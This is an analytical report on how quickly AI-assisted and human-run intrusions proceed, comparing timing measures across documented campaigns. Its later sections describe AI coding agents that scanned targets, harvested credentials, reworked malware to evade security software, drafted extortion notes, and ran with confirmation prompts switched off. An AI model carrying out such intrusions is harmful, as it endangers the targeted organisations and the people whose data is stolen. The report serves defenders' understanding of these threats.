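# How fast AI agents carry out targeted network intrusions

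## The stages of an intrusion and the clocks used to time it

A targeted intrusion is a break-in to a chosen organisation's computer systems, carried out in several stages towards a goal such as espionage or extortion. Traditionally, a human operator types the commands, reads the output and decides what to do next. Since 2024, AI developers and security companies have documented intrusions in which language models did part of this work, and many of their accounts give a duration, from minutes to weeks. Defenders care about these durations because they have to detect intruders and shut them out before they take the data. The figures are hard to compare, however, because their publishers start and stop the clock at different moments.

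### From choosing a target to taking the data

Tarnfield Pumps, an invented company, has 400 employees and a new pump design that a competitor would pay for. The operator chooses Tarnfield because of that design. This makes the intrusion targeted, unlike the more common kind of cybercrime, in which criminals try many potential victims and exploit whichever ones they can.

Next comes reconnaissance, in which the operator learns from outside which of Tarnfield's systems face the internet, who runs its IT and which suppliers it uses. Staff who work from home connect through a gateway, a device that sits between the internet and the internal network. The gateway's maker has just published a patch that fixes a flaw in the device's software, but Tarnfield has not installed it.

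Initial access is the first foothold inside the network. At Tarnfield it comes through the flaw in the gateway, which is a typical way in. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the yearly statistics from Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, reports that attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 32% of the 2025 investigations where the firm could identify the entry route. They used deception by telephone in 11% and email phishing in 6%.

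The gateway holds nothing worth selling, so the operator searches it for credentials, which are passwords, keys or login tokens that open other systems. The operator finds an administrator's password and from then on looks much like an employee at work, which makes the intrusion harder to spot. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) reports that 82% of the security company's detections in 2025 involved no malicious software, up from 51% in 2020. Intruders increasingly relied on valid accounts and on programs already on the machines.

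The operator uses the password to move from the gateway to the file server. This is lateral movement, the step from the first compromised system to others in the same organisation. The next stage is collection, in which the operator finds the drawings among several hundred thousand files and packs them together. The theft ends with exfiltration, the copying of data out of the target's systems. In a ransom attack, the intruder would usually go on to encrypt Tarnfield's systems or destroy its backups.

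In real intrusions, intruders rarely go through these stages just once and in order. When they reach a new system, they often have to explore it and look for more passwords before moving on. In many of the 2025 cases where Mandiant found data theft, the intruders had targeted credentials and information about the network, which they could use to get deeper in.

### One intrusion, five clocks

Suppose the operator instead pays a criminal group that specialises in initial access to break into Tarnfield. Mandiant found this division of labour in 9% of its investigations in 2025, up from 4% in 2022. The whole case might then run as follows.

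| Day and time | Event |
|---|---|
| Day 1, 09:00 | The operator chooses Tarnfield and begins reconnaissance |
| Day 4 | The gateway's maker releases the patch |
| Day 6 | An unrelated intruder exploits the flaw at another company, the first known case anywhere |
| Day 10, 22:00:00 | The access group breaks into Tarnfield's gateway |
| Day 10, 22:00:20 | The access group's script installs the operator's remote-control program |
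| Day 11, 08:30 | The operator gets up, connects and starts looking for passwords |
| Day 11, 09:00 | The operator moves to the file server |
| Day 11, 18:00 | The last of the drawings reaches the operator |
| Day 52 | A Tarnfield administrator notices an account that nobody recognises |

Five clocks are in common use, and each gives this one intrusion a different length.

| Clock | Starts | Stops | Reading at Tarnfield |
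|---|---|---|---|
| Time to exploit | Release of the patch | First known exploitation of the flaw, at any organisation | 2 days |
| Hand-off time | The access group's earliest activity inside | The earliest activity inside by the group that takes over | 20 seconds |
| Breakout time | Initial access | First lateral movement | 11 hours |
| Time to objective | A stated starting point | The intruder has what they came for | 20 hours from initial access, or 10 days and 9 hours from the choice of target |
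| Dwell time | Initial access | Detection | 42 days |

An account of the Tarnfield case could accurately lead with either the 20-second hand-off or the 42-day dwell time. The hand-off was fast because a script carried it out, and the breakout was slow because the operator was asleep for most of it. The drawings were gone by the evening of day 11, and the remaining 41 days of dwell time reflect how closely Tarnfield watched its own network. The time to exploit measures the flaw, so it would have been two days for every company that owned the gateway, including those that no one attacked.

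Time to objective is closest to what most people mean by how long a break-in took. It is also the easiest measure to distort, because people can choose different starting points. Leaving out the nine days of reconnaissance cuts the Tarnfield figure from more than ten days to less than one.

### Models that advise and models that act

A language model on its own produces text. Tarnfield's operator could use one as an adviser by describing what the gateway contains, asking where an administrator's password is likely to be, and then typing the commands. This may save the operator hours of looking things up, but the operator still has to carry out every step, so the intrusion pauses while they sleep.

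An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it, for example, run a program or connect to another machine. The model chooses an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose the next action. This loop continues until the agent reaches its goal, hits a limit or is told to stop. An agentic framework is software that manages several agents. It splits a goal into tasks, assigns them to different agents and keeps a shared record of progress. At Tarnfield, one agent might search the gateway for passwords while another mapped the internal network, and any password one found would go into the record for the other to use.

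The difference affects only some of the clocks. In the Tarnfield intrusion, nothing happened for ten and a half hours between the hand-off at 22:00:20 and the operator's arrival at 08:30. An agent could have started work at once, and the breakout time might then have been minutes. The time to exploit would have stayed at two days. The dwell time might also have stayed at 42 days, unless the agent had been noisy enough to set off an alarm.

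Speed also depends heavily on how the operator sets up the agents. Many operators would want an approval point, where the agents wait for a human to review their findings and permit the next stage. If the operator had placed one just before lateral movement and then gone to bed, most of the overnight delay would have returned.

Some real cases fall between adviser and agent. Mandiant investigated a password-stealing program called QUIETVAULT, which checked whether the infected computer had an AI command-line tool installed. If it found one, it used the tool to search for configuration files, following an instruction that the malware's makers had written in advance. The model was acting on a live system, but no one had given it an intrusion to run. Mandiant saw intruders in 2025 use AI mostly to be more productive at tasks such as reconnaissance, social engineering and writing malware.

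### Current readings

The general figures below therefore describe intruders of every kind, most of them people using conventional tools. They are a baseline for judging any claim about agents. Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

Time to exploit has fallen furthest. Mandiant puts the mean at 63 days for 2018, 32 days for 2021 and 2022, 5 days for 2023, minus 1 day for 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days for 2025. The figures for 2021 to 2023 come from an earlier Mandiant analysis, summarised in Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*.

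The clock for time to exploit starts when the patch comes out, so the time is negative for a zero-day, a flaw that intruders exploit before its maker has a patch ready. If intruders first exploited four flaws 40 days before the patch, 10 days before it, 2 days after it and 20 days after it, the mean would be (−40 − 10 + 2 + 20) / 4 = −7 days, even though they exploited half of the flaws only after the patch. The mean can also drop without anyone working faster. It falls when zero-days make up a larger share of the flaws, or when a software maker takes an extra month to patch a flaw that intruders are already using.

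CrowdStrike (2026), introducing its *2026 Threat Hunting Report*, instead starts the clock at the release of a public proof of concept, a published demonstration that a flaw can be exploited. For flaws with a public proof of concept, 88% of the exploitation that the company observed from January to June 2026 came within 48 hours of that release. Some of this early activity is not seriously hostile. After the disclosure of one Linux flaw in April 2026, about 94% of the events that CrowdStrike saw in the first 24 hours involved people testing the published code. Activity linked to a Belarusian group appeared a little over 20 hours after the disclosure.

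Mandiant found that the median time between initial access and the hand-off to another criminal group fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The fall largely reflects a change in how criminals do business with each other. In 2022 the delay more often included the time it took to advertise the access on an underground forum and find a buyer. Kutscher (2026) explains in the post *M-Trends 2026* that access groups now increasingly install their partner's preferred malware or tunnels during the original infection. Mandiant counts the arrival of that software as the partner's earliest activity, whether or not anyone is at the keyboard.

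One ransom case from 2025 shows the delay between the hand-off and hands-on work by a person. An employee's browser downloaded a malicious file from a compromised website. About 70 minutes later, the access group used that file to install a tunnelling program belonging to its partner, which Mandiant tracks as UNC2165. UNC2165 began working interactively about 45 minutes after that. It then stole credentials, moved through the network, copied out terabytes of data, destroyed the backups and deployed ransomware. The hand-off time was about 70 minutes, but the defenders had nearly two hours before anyone began exploring their network.

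Breakout time is CrowdStrike's measure, and its averages cover criminal intrusions only. State espionage is not in them.

| Year | Average breakout time in criminal intrusions (CrowdStrike) |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 98 minutes |
| 2022 | 84 minutes |
| 2023 | 62 minutes |
| 2024 | 48 minutes |
| 2025 | 29 minutes |

The fastest breakout in 2025 took 27 seconds. Breakout time most recently fell by about 40%, from 48 minutes to 29. CrowdStrike describes this as a 65% increase in speed, which is correct if speed means breakouts per hour.

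An intruder can have a short breakout time and still get nothing, and some thefts have no breakout time at all. CrowdStrike describes an attack on a US law firm by CHATTY SPIDER, its name for a criminal group that takes data only from the first computer it reaches and the shared folders that computer can open. A caller persuaded an employee to grant remote access to a workstation. Within three minutes, the firm's firewall had blocked an attempt to send files out. The group switched to a cloud storage service and was copying data to it just after the fourth minute. CrowdStrike titles the case "Initial Access to Exfiltration in Four Minutes", but that is the time to the start of exfiltration. On its timeline, the copying continued until almost 1 hour and 26 minutes, and the company's analysts detected the intruders before they had finished. Had the group reached its objective, the time to objective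 would have been at least twenty times the four minutes in the title. CrowdStrike also reports a case from the first half of 2026 with less than five minutes between account takeover and data theft, and that figure may also measure only the time to the start of the theft.

Dwell time, by contrast, has risen since 2023. Mandiant's global median fell from 416 days in 2011 to 10 in 2023, then rose to 11 in 2024 and 14 in 2025. This is consistent with the breakout figures, because dwell time depends as much on the defender as on the intruder. In 2025, the median was 9 days when organisations discovered the intrusion themselves, 25 when an outside party such as the police or a security company told them, and 7 when the intruder told them, usually with a ransom demand. A gang that works faster and sends its demand sooner will therefore reduce dwell time.

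Mandiant worked on a case in which the same organisation suffered two such intrusions in close succession. The first ended with stolen customer data and ransomware across the network. During the clean-up, an employee ran another malicious program and a different criminal group got in. The security team was already on high alert and removed the second group within two hours of its entry.

The median also excludes intrusions that nobody discovers, and it combines very different kinds of intruder. In 2025, median dwell time was 9 days for ransomware cases and 122 days for espionage, where the intruder aims to stay in the network.

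## A slow espionage campaign run by people: BRICKSTORM

BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a program that gives intruders hidden remote access to a machine they have already compromised. Governments and security companies link its users to the Chinese state. The security company NVISO traced its use against European industries back to at least 2022. The published evidence suggests that people carried out the intrusions by hand. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mandiant found intruders working hands-on at American victims, mostly between 01:00 and 10:00 UTC, which is 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing. The intruders went undetected for 393 days on average.

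### Who the intruders were after

From March 2025, Mandiant responded to intrusions at law firms, technology companies, providers of online software and outsourcers that run business processes for other firms. An outsourcer's network can lead to its customers' networks, and a technology company's source code can help intruders find new zero-days. The intruders targeted the mailboxes of developers, system administrators and people working on matters of economic or intelligence interest to China. They also downloaded whole collections of source code.

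Government bodies were targets too. *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and their Canadian counterpart, reports that the victims were mainly in government services and information technology.

More than one group may have carried out these intrusions, so the durations below may come from different teams. Google attributes the American cases to UNC5221, which it has since renamed Armory Castle, and to closely related groups. CrowdStrike calls the intruders in its own BRICKSTORM cases WARP PANDA. Its *Unveiling WARP PANDA* describes intrusions at US legal, technology and manufacturing organisations, and the company says several neighbouring groups may share the backdoor.

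### Machines that security software does not cover

Most large organisations run software on their laptops and servers that records what programs do and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Network appliances, such as firewalls, remote-access gateways and storage devices, usually cannot run this software. Yoder and colleagues add that organisations often leave appliances out of their inventories and central logging, so an intruder on one may leave no record that a security team would read.

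The intruders often started on such an appliance and probably captured passwords there. They then used valid credentials to reach VMware vCenter, which administrators use to manage an organisation's virtual machines (computers simulated in software). Whoever controls vCenter can copy any of those machines. In at least two cases the intruders copied particularly sensitive ones, such as domain controllers, the servers that hold the organisation's account credentials. The original machines probably ran security software, but the intruders never switched the copies on, so their security software never ran.

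Individual steps like this one could be quick. In an example log from Mandiant, copying a domain controller took about four and a half minutes. The intruder deleted the copy 28 minutes after starting to make it, presumably after taking the credentials.

### Keeping the access

The intruders worked to keep their access. They typically used one compromised appliance for most of their work and held two or more others in reserve. They disguised BRICKSTORM as part of the appliance's own software, and CISA found that the program reinstalls itself if something interrupts it. WARP PANDA cleared logs and altered file timestamps. Mandiant never saw the same malware sample or control domain at two victims, so a company that caught the intruders could give others little to search for.

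The intruders also responded to the defenders. After one organisation began investigating, they installed a copy of BRICKSTORM there that was set to stay silent until a date months ahead. *From BRICKSTORM to GRIMBOLT* (Ukhanov, Sislo and colleagues, 2026) describes a related group that replaced BRICKSTORM with a newer backdoor in September 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the group had planned the change or was reacting to investigators.

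A clean-up did not always end the intrusion. The Hacker News (2026) summarises a case from the security company Volexity in which investigators found intruders in September 2025, at least 18 months after they had broken in. After the clean-up, the intruders used stolen administrator credentials to get back in through the firewall. Volexity then discovered that they had also compromised the firm that managed the victim's IT, which was probably how they first got in.

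### Time to get in and time spent inside

All these figures describe how long the intruders had access. They do not give the time that the break-in took.

| Cases | Measured by | Clock | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage investigations in 2025 | Mandiant | Dwell time | 122 days (median) |
| BRICKSTORM investigations from March 2025 | Yoder and colleagues at Mandiant | Dwell time | 393 days (mean) |
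| One WARP PANDA victim | CrowdStrike | October 2023 to mid-2025 | 22 months |
| One organisation that CISA helped | CISA | First dated access to last confirmed access | About 510 days |

The 22-month figure comes from CrowdStrike's 2026 threat report, as summarised in NTD's *China Steals AI Capabilities It Can’t Build, Cybersecurity Firm Says* (2026). It describes a single victim, and security companies tend to publicise their most striking cases. The 122-day median covers espionage much more broadly, but Mandiant gives the same number for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who are hired under false identities. Mandiant does not make clear whether it pooled the two groups. If it did, the median is only partly about break-ins.

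The gap between 122 and 393 days also arises partly because the first figure is a median and the second is a mean. Five intrusions lasting 30, 60, 122, 400 and 1,353 days would have a median of 122 and a mean of 393. BRICKSTORM intrusions may well have lasted longer than most espionage intrusions, but comparing these two figures exaggerates the difference.

The CISA case is the best evidence of how quickly the intruders moved once they started. On 11 April 2024 they connected to the victim's public-facing web server through an existing hidden control page. The same day they moved to a domain controller in the outer part of the network and copied its account database. On 12 April they reached a domain controller in the internal network and copied its account database too. It contained an outside IT provider's credentials, which they used to move to vCenter and install BRICKSTORM. CISA dates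 the move to vCenter only to April 2024. The intruders kept their access until at least 3 September 2025.

People with ordinary tools went from a web server to the accounts of the internal network in two calendar days, then stayed for more than 16 months. If a team of agents made the same moves in three hours, the fair comparison would be with those two days. Comparing the three hours with 510 days would give a speed-up of about 4,000 times, but nearly all of that would come from counting the time the spies spent listening.

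Even the two days may not be the full time the intruders took to reach their objective. CISA could not establish when or how they first got into the web server, so the hidden page might have been there for an hour or for months. CISA also does not say when they stole whatever they ultimately wanted. They may have spent some of the later months looking for it, in which case their long stay was not entirely a choice.

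### Why a spy would stay

A criminal who steals customer data for ransom needs only one copy, but a spy who reads a trade lawyer's email has to stay in the network to read next month's messages. Access also has uses that nobody planned at the start. WARP PANDA probably used one victim's network for basic reconnaissance against a government body in the Asia-Pacific region. It also downloaded files belonging to a victim's network engineers and incident responders, which could help an intruder predict how the defenders would act.

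Intruders can keep access for a long time only if nobody notices them, and working quickly makes them easier to detect. Scanning a whole network, trying passwords on many machines or moving large volumes of data in one night leaves records that differ from those of an ordinary working day. An intruder who already has a valid password and uses it a few times a week leaves far fewer unusual records.

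Rushing an intrusion can lose a spy more time than it saves. As a rough illustration, suppose the chance of discovery is 0.25% on each day inside the network, so the average stay is 1 / 0.0025 = 400 days. If rushing the entry saves five days but adds a one-in-ten chance that the defenders notice immediately, the expected loss is 0.1 × 400 = 40 days of access, eight times what the rush saved. A ransom gang has little use for those 400 days because it mainly wants to finish before the defenders can respond. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, criminals aimed for immediate impact and spies for persistence.

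Intruders do not fully control how long they stay. *Prolific Chinese espionage group exploits BeyondTrust zero-day* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Armory Castle's first known exploitation of a zero-day in BeyondTrust's remote-support software was on 29 August 2026, and that the company detected and contained it on 28 September. That is 30 days, far below the group's earlier average. But BeyondTrust found the activity a day after confirmation that intruders were exploiting zero-days in another company's security product. More alert defenders may explain the short stay better than any change in how the intruders worked.

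### What AI could and could not shorten

AI could probably save the most time in preparation. BeyondTrust says that the group changes its infrastructure and tools for every victim, and somebody has to build, test and disguise each new set. Language models could do much of that programming and help find flaws in appliances. Markovic (2026) reports in *VMware vCenter zero-day exploited for months before patch* that Armory Castle used a vCenter flaw for months before a patch existed, and the work of finding it must have come earlier. Time saved before initial access would not show up in breakout time or dwell time.

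Agents have less time to save when a flaw is already public. According to NTD, CrowdStrike found that several Chinese groups exploited new flaws two to six days after public disclosure or the release of demonstration code. Agents might cut those days to hours. Some of the entry work is already automated. In the FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), agencies from seven countries describe a different set of Chinese intruders who scan for weaknesses with conventional tools and then continue by hand.

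Once inside, an agent could work during the fifteen hours a day when the BRICKSTORM operators were mostly absent. In the CISA case, this might have reduced the two days to one, or to a few hours. Agents could also sort and translate stolen mail. That may be the safest way for a spy to use them, since reading a copy on the spy's own computer creates no activity on the victim's network.

Other delays depend on the victim. At one organisation, the intruders planted a program on vCenter that could capture passwords as people logged in. However fast the intruder is, this method yields nothing until an administrator next logs in. Similarly, an agent looking for information in new messages has to wait for people to write them. An operator who tells an agent to move slowly, so that it blends in with the staff, also gives up much of the speed that made the agent attractive.

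Faster work could still matter a great deal to an espionage service, because it frees people to go after more targets. The GTG-1002 and VAPOR PANDA campaigns, whose operators used agents, are better evidence on this point than BRICKSTORM.

### The missing first months

Many organisations keep logs for 90 days and then delete them. At Tarnfield, where the dwell time was 42 days, investigators would still have had the record of the break-in. If the intruder had stayed for 393 days, the oldest surviving log would have dated from about day 303 of the intrusion. The entry, the first lateral movement and probably the first theft would have disappeared from the logs months earlier.

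This happened in many of the BRICKSTORM investigations. Yoder and colleagues found that the intruders had used a zero-day to get in in at least one case, but the evidence was often gone. Ukhanov and colleagues could not confirm the entry route in their cases either, although the related group had been active since at least mid-2024. Longer retention would only partly solve the problem, because many appliances have little storage and send nothing to the central logs, and the intruders ran scripts to hide how they had entered.

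When the logs are gone, investigators rely on whatever evidence survives, such as old backups or files on the appliance. This evidence can show that an intruder was present by a certain date, but the intruder may have arrived earlier. Some of the published lengths of stay are therefore minimums, such as Volexity's "at least 18 months".

The gaps also distort any estimate of how fast human spies normally break in. Investigators can time the entry most easily when they catch the intruder within 90 days, and those intruders are more likely to have been careless, hurried or unlucky. For patient intruders, who are the most natural comparison for a state's AI agents, investigators usually have a dwell time but no entry time. The two days in April 2024 are a rare exception, but they come from one organisation and the moment of entry is missing.

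## Operators with an AI assistant, 2024 to early 2026

The BRICKSTORM investigators could examine the victims' machines but often had no record of the break-in. AI developers, by contrast, can read what an operator asked a model to do, sometimes over months, but may not know what happened on the victim's network. Their reports from 2024 and January 2025 describe operators who used chatbots as advisers. From mid-2025, reports from developers and security companies also describe operators who let a model work directly on victims' systems.

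### Research, translation and scripts

On 14 February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft published companion reports on five state-linked groups, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), the groups mostly looked up public information, translated texts, searched for coding errors and wrote basic scripts. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) reports that Forest Blizzard, a Russian military intelligence group, asked about satellite communications and radar imaging. Emerald Sleet, from North Korea, looked for think tanks and experts to approach and drafted text for phishing emails. The Chinese group Charcoal Typhoon came closest to a live intrusion. Microsoft says it asked about advanced commands and deeper access, which would suit someone already inside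 a network.

Microsoft described AI as "another productivity tool" for these groups. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI had seen a particularly new technique, and their research found no significant attack that used the models they monitored closely. OpenAI added that in earlier tests with outside security experts, GPT-4 had offered only limited help beyond what public non-AI tools already made possible.

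A year later, Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) described how government-backed groups from more than 20 countries had used the company's Gemini chatbot. Google did the research during 2024, a spokesperson told TechTarget. Iranian groups used Gemini most. Chinese groups used it much as IT administrators would to streamline their work, but they also asked about lateral movement, exfiltration and avoiding detection. Google concluded that AI let intruders work "faster and at higher volume", but saw no sign that it gave them new capabilities.

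That conclusion about speed is a judgement by Google's analysts. They had examined requests to Gemini's web application, which don't show how long an intrusion took, so a group that saved an afternoon on a script would have looked much the same as one that saved a month.

In November 2025, Google (2025) reported that, within the previous year, attackers had gone from using AI only for productivity gains to also deploying malware that used AI during active operations. Google's next update, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), still described productivity gains in the last quarter of 2025, much like those Mandiant saw that year, so both kinds of use were going on at the same time.

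### Seventeen extortion victims in a month

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's agentic tool for programmers, to steal data and threaten to publish it. Anthropic tracks the operation as GTG-2002. It counted at least 17 organisations that the operation had potentially affected "in just the last month", including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

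The model took part in every stage. It scanned thousands of remote-access gateways and sorted the vulnerable ones by country and technology. Inside the victims' networks, it mapped systems, collected credentials and supported lateral movement. When early attempts to hide malicious programs from security software failed, it produced new versions. It then extracted data, sorted it by potential value, and studied the victims' finances to suggest a ransom. It also drafted the ransom notes, for amounts between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin.

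The operator set the goal and wrote standing instructions for the model, with preferred methods, a way of ranking targets and a routine for each new network. Anthropic also published simulated session summaries that show the kind of direction the operator gave, such as supplying access details for companies, dropping several commercial targets and concentrating on a government financial institution. The summaries also indicate that the operator had turned off the tool's requests for confirmation before each action.

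It is less clear how much Claude decided for itself. Anthropic reports that Claude made tactical and strategic decisions, including how to get into networks and which data to take, but the same report describes its role during live break-ins as assistance and guidance. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, went further, describing Claude as "executing the operation end-to-end" in an interview with The Verge quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. Anthropic did not publish a count of the operator's instructions and Claude's actions, which would help settle the question.

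It also did not publish the time spent on any single victim. Seventeen victims in 30 days is one every 1.8 days, but this rate doesn't show how long each intrusion took, because an operator's agents can work on several networks at once. If each intrusion took 1.8 days, the operator could have handled them one after another. If each took 10 days, an average of about six would have been under way at any time (17 / 30 new intrusions per day × 10 days = 5.7).

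The ransom notes set a payment deadline of 48 to 72 hours. If time to objective is measured until the criminal receives the money, it includes those two or three days, which a faster model cannot shorten.

### Nine months against Vietnamese targets

In another case from the same report, a Chinese intruder used Claude throughout a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese critical infrastructure. The intruder appears to have compromised major telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural management systems, probably to collect intelligence.

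Anthropic found that Claude helped the intruder with 12 of the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' techniques. The 14 include initial access, lateral movement and exfiltration. Claude wrote scanning tools, analysed reconnaissance results and helped to plan lateral movement. Anthropic describes its role as that of an adviser, programmer and analyst.

The score of 12 out of 14 counts the tactics for which the operator used the assistant. An operator who asked one question about each of 12 tactics would get the same score as one who had the assistant do all the work in them, so the score cannot show how much time was saved.

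The nine months are equally hard to interpret because they cover several victims and probably include time spent collecting information after the break-ins, as the long stays in the BRICKSTORM cases did. Claude may have cut individual tasks from days to hours without shortening the campaign. Anthropic gives no dates for the break-ins, so nobody outside the company can check this.

### More than 600 firewalls in 38 days

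Amazon's cloud business, AWS, investigated a Russian-speaking operator, or possibly a small group, who seemed to be after money. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) reports that the operator compromised more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. These dates match when the operator's servers were first and last seen, so the campaign may have started earlier.

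The average is about 16 firewalls a day, but this rate covers only initial access. Some organisations owned several of the devices, and AWS does not give the number of organisations. The operator then copied complete credential databases at several organisations and targeted their backup servers, which often precedes a ransom attack. AWS does not report that any ransomware followed, so the case has no time-to-objective figure.

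The number of firewalls is also weak evidence of what AI contributed. The operator found login pages that were open to the internet and tried commonly reused passwords on accounts with no second login check, a method criminals have long carried out with ordinary scripts. AWS saw no sign that the operator exploited flaws in the devices.

AI mattered more once the operator was inside a network. The operator used at least two commercial AI services to write tools, plan attacks and produce commands. In one case, the operator used a model only for advice, giving it the full layout of a victim's network, including working credentials, and asking for a plan to reach systems that the existing tools could not.

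The operator did badly against defended systems. In its notes, it repeatedly recorded targets that had installed the patch, had closed the network port the attack needed, or ran an operating system without the flaw. It described the important systems at one confirmed victim as "well-protected". AWS found that the AI-written plans were technically accurate, but that the operator struggled to adapt them when a network differed from what the plan assumed. The operator usually responded by moving on to an easier victim.

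The GTG-2002 operator also picked victims opportunistically from scan results, so neither campaign was fully targeted, although both went through several stages of a targeted intrusion. An operator who wants Tarnfield's pump design cannot move on to another victim.

### The breach of Mexican government bodies

In the Mexican case, the intruder targeted specific institutions and the model played a more active role. The Israeli company Gambit Security recovered records from the intruder's servers and published a first account in late February 2026, followed by a technical report on 10 April. The intruder used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

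Reports of the case disagree on how long the activity lasted. According to Claims Journal (2026), which covered the first account, it began in December 2025 and lasted roughly a month. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) puts it between late December and mid-February, about seven weeks. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and private citizen records* gives two and a half months. The reports also disagree on the number of victims. Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* lists ten government bodies and a financial institution, while the accounts that followed the technical report give nine government agencies.

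The seven-week figure is the most useful of the three because Check Point Research gives both a start and an end. It covers all nine agencies, an average of about five and a half days each, though the intruder may well have worked on several at once. The stolen material included tax, vehicle and civil registry records and totaled 150 gigabytes, according to the first account.

Claude Code worked interactively on the victims' systems, mapping networks and obtaining higher privileges. GPT-4.1 analysed data from the compromised servers, and its findings became tasks for new Claude sessions. Check Point Research compares this design with that of GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025.

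One of the victims was the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, follows the intrusion from the first compromise of the utility's office network in January 2026. The intruder, who had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment, had asked Claude to explore that network. Within hours of gaining access, Claude found a server that connected the office network to the systems monitoring and controlling the utility's machinery, and identified it as a valuable target.

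Claude then tried to guess the server's password and failed. Dragos found no further evidence that the intruder reached the industrial systems. The server's login page relied only on a single password, but this stopped an attacker that had found the right machine within hours.

None of the four campaigns has a published time from initial access to theft at a single organisation.

| Campaign | Measured by | What the clock covers | Length | Victims |
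|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002 extortion | Anthropic | Recent activity, as of August 2025 | About a month | At least 17 organisations |
| Vietnamese infrastructure | Anthropic | The whole campaign, with no dates given | 9 months | Number not given |
| FortiGate firewalls | AWS | First to last sighting of the operator's servers | 38 days | More than 600 devices |
| Mexican government | Gambit, as summarised by Check Point Research | Late December 2025 to mid-February 2026 | About 7 weeks | 9 agencies |

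### Faster tools and faster reading

The clearest evidence that AI saved time comes from tool development. Claude wrote all 17,000 lines of the Monterrey intruder's main program. A separate program for controlling compromised machines went from a basic version to one fit for regular use within two days. Dragos estimates that AI cut development time from days or weeks to hours.

That range is too wide to give a useful speed-up. It allows a speed-up of 3, if three working days became eight hours (24 / 8), or 40, if three working weeks became three hours (120 / 3). Dragos did not time a human team on the same job, and an experienced intruder might not have done it at all, because the program relied on publicly known techniques and existing tools could have handled many of them. For that intruder, the fair comparison is with the time needed to find those tools and fit them together.

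AWS found that the FortiGate operator's reconnaissance tool worked but failed in unusual conditions. Yet the operator had so many tools that AWS would normally have suspected a well-resourced development team. Without AI, someone with limited skills might not have been able to build even a crude tool, let alone within hours.

Models also shortened the time between collecting information and using it. In the GTG-2002 case, Claude sorted through several victims' data and pulled out thousands of personal, financial and medical records. At Monterrey, it read enough about an unfamiliar industrial product to judge what the server was for. Dragos says people usually take considerably longer to map and prioritise such a network, though it gives no figure. The gain is plausible because much of this work is reading, and a model can read through a long list of machines or files far faster than a person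 can.

Both kinds of saving let one operator take on more victims. Klein said a single person could now do what might once have required a team. But an operation can also have many victims without a model carrying out the break-ins. Check Point Research describes one such operation, Bissa Scanner, with more than 900 confirmed compromises since September 2025. The scanner did the mass exploitation, and the operator used Claude Code to understand and repair the scanning software and to decide which victims deserved attention.

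### Where the work still waited for a person

Records from Mexico give a rough estimate of how often the operator had to step in. According to Gambit's figures, as given by Check Point Research, the operator entered 1,088 prompts over 34 sessions and the AI carried out 5,317 commands. That is an average of about five commands per prompt and 32 prompts per session. The operator typed far less than a conventional intrusion would need, but still had to prompt the model more than a thousand times.

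Suppose the operator spent five minutes on each prompt, including reading the previous results, and each command took 30 seconds. These timings are invented but plausible. The prompts would have taken about 91 hours and the commands about 44, a total of 135 of the 1,176 hours in seven weeks. A model that ran commands twice as fast would have saved 22 hours. The operator could have saved much more by letting the model continue overnight.

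The operators also had to decide what to do when an attack failed. The FortiGate operator could get a new plan from a model within minutes, but could not work out why the old one had failed or adapt it to the network. That inability was partly a matter of skill, and the published cases may lean towards careless or inexperienced intruders. The FortiGate operator left plans, passwords and victims' data unencrypted on a publicly accessible server. According to Check Point Research, all the operations in its digest came to light through such mistakes or through monitoring by AI providers. A more careful operator with the same models might have got further into the defended networks, and would have been less likely to leave a record of how long the intrusion took.

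## The GTG-1002 espionage campaign, September 2025

In the earlier cases, operators still typed instructions for each step. In September 2025, a group that Anthropic tracks as GTG-1002 used software to do most of that prompting. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how copies of Claude Code worked on several targets at once, while people chose the targets and approved moves between stages. It also reports how long two parts of the work took and lists the human time separately.

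### About 30 targets and a handful of break-ins

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, when one of its automated monitoring systems raised an alarm. Logan Graham, who leads the company's team for testing dangerous capabilities, told Congress on 17 December that this was within two weeks of the group's first confirmed offensive activity (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities. It published its findings about seven weeks later, on 13 November.

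The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions and did not name the victims. VentureBeat puts the number at four, which would be about 13% of the targets. Some coverage confused targets with victims. For example, CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by reporting that at least 30 organisations were breached.

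Both of Anthropic's timed examples describe work that succeeded. Because the success rate was low, the agents may have spent many more hours on targets they never got into, but Anthropic gives no durations for those.

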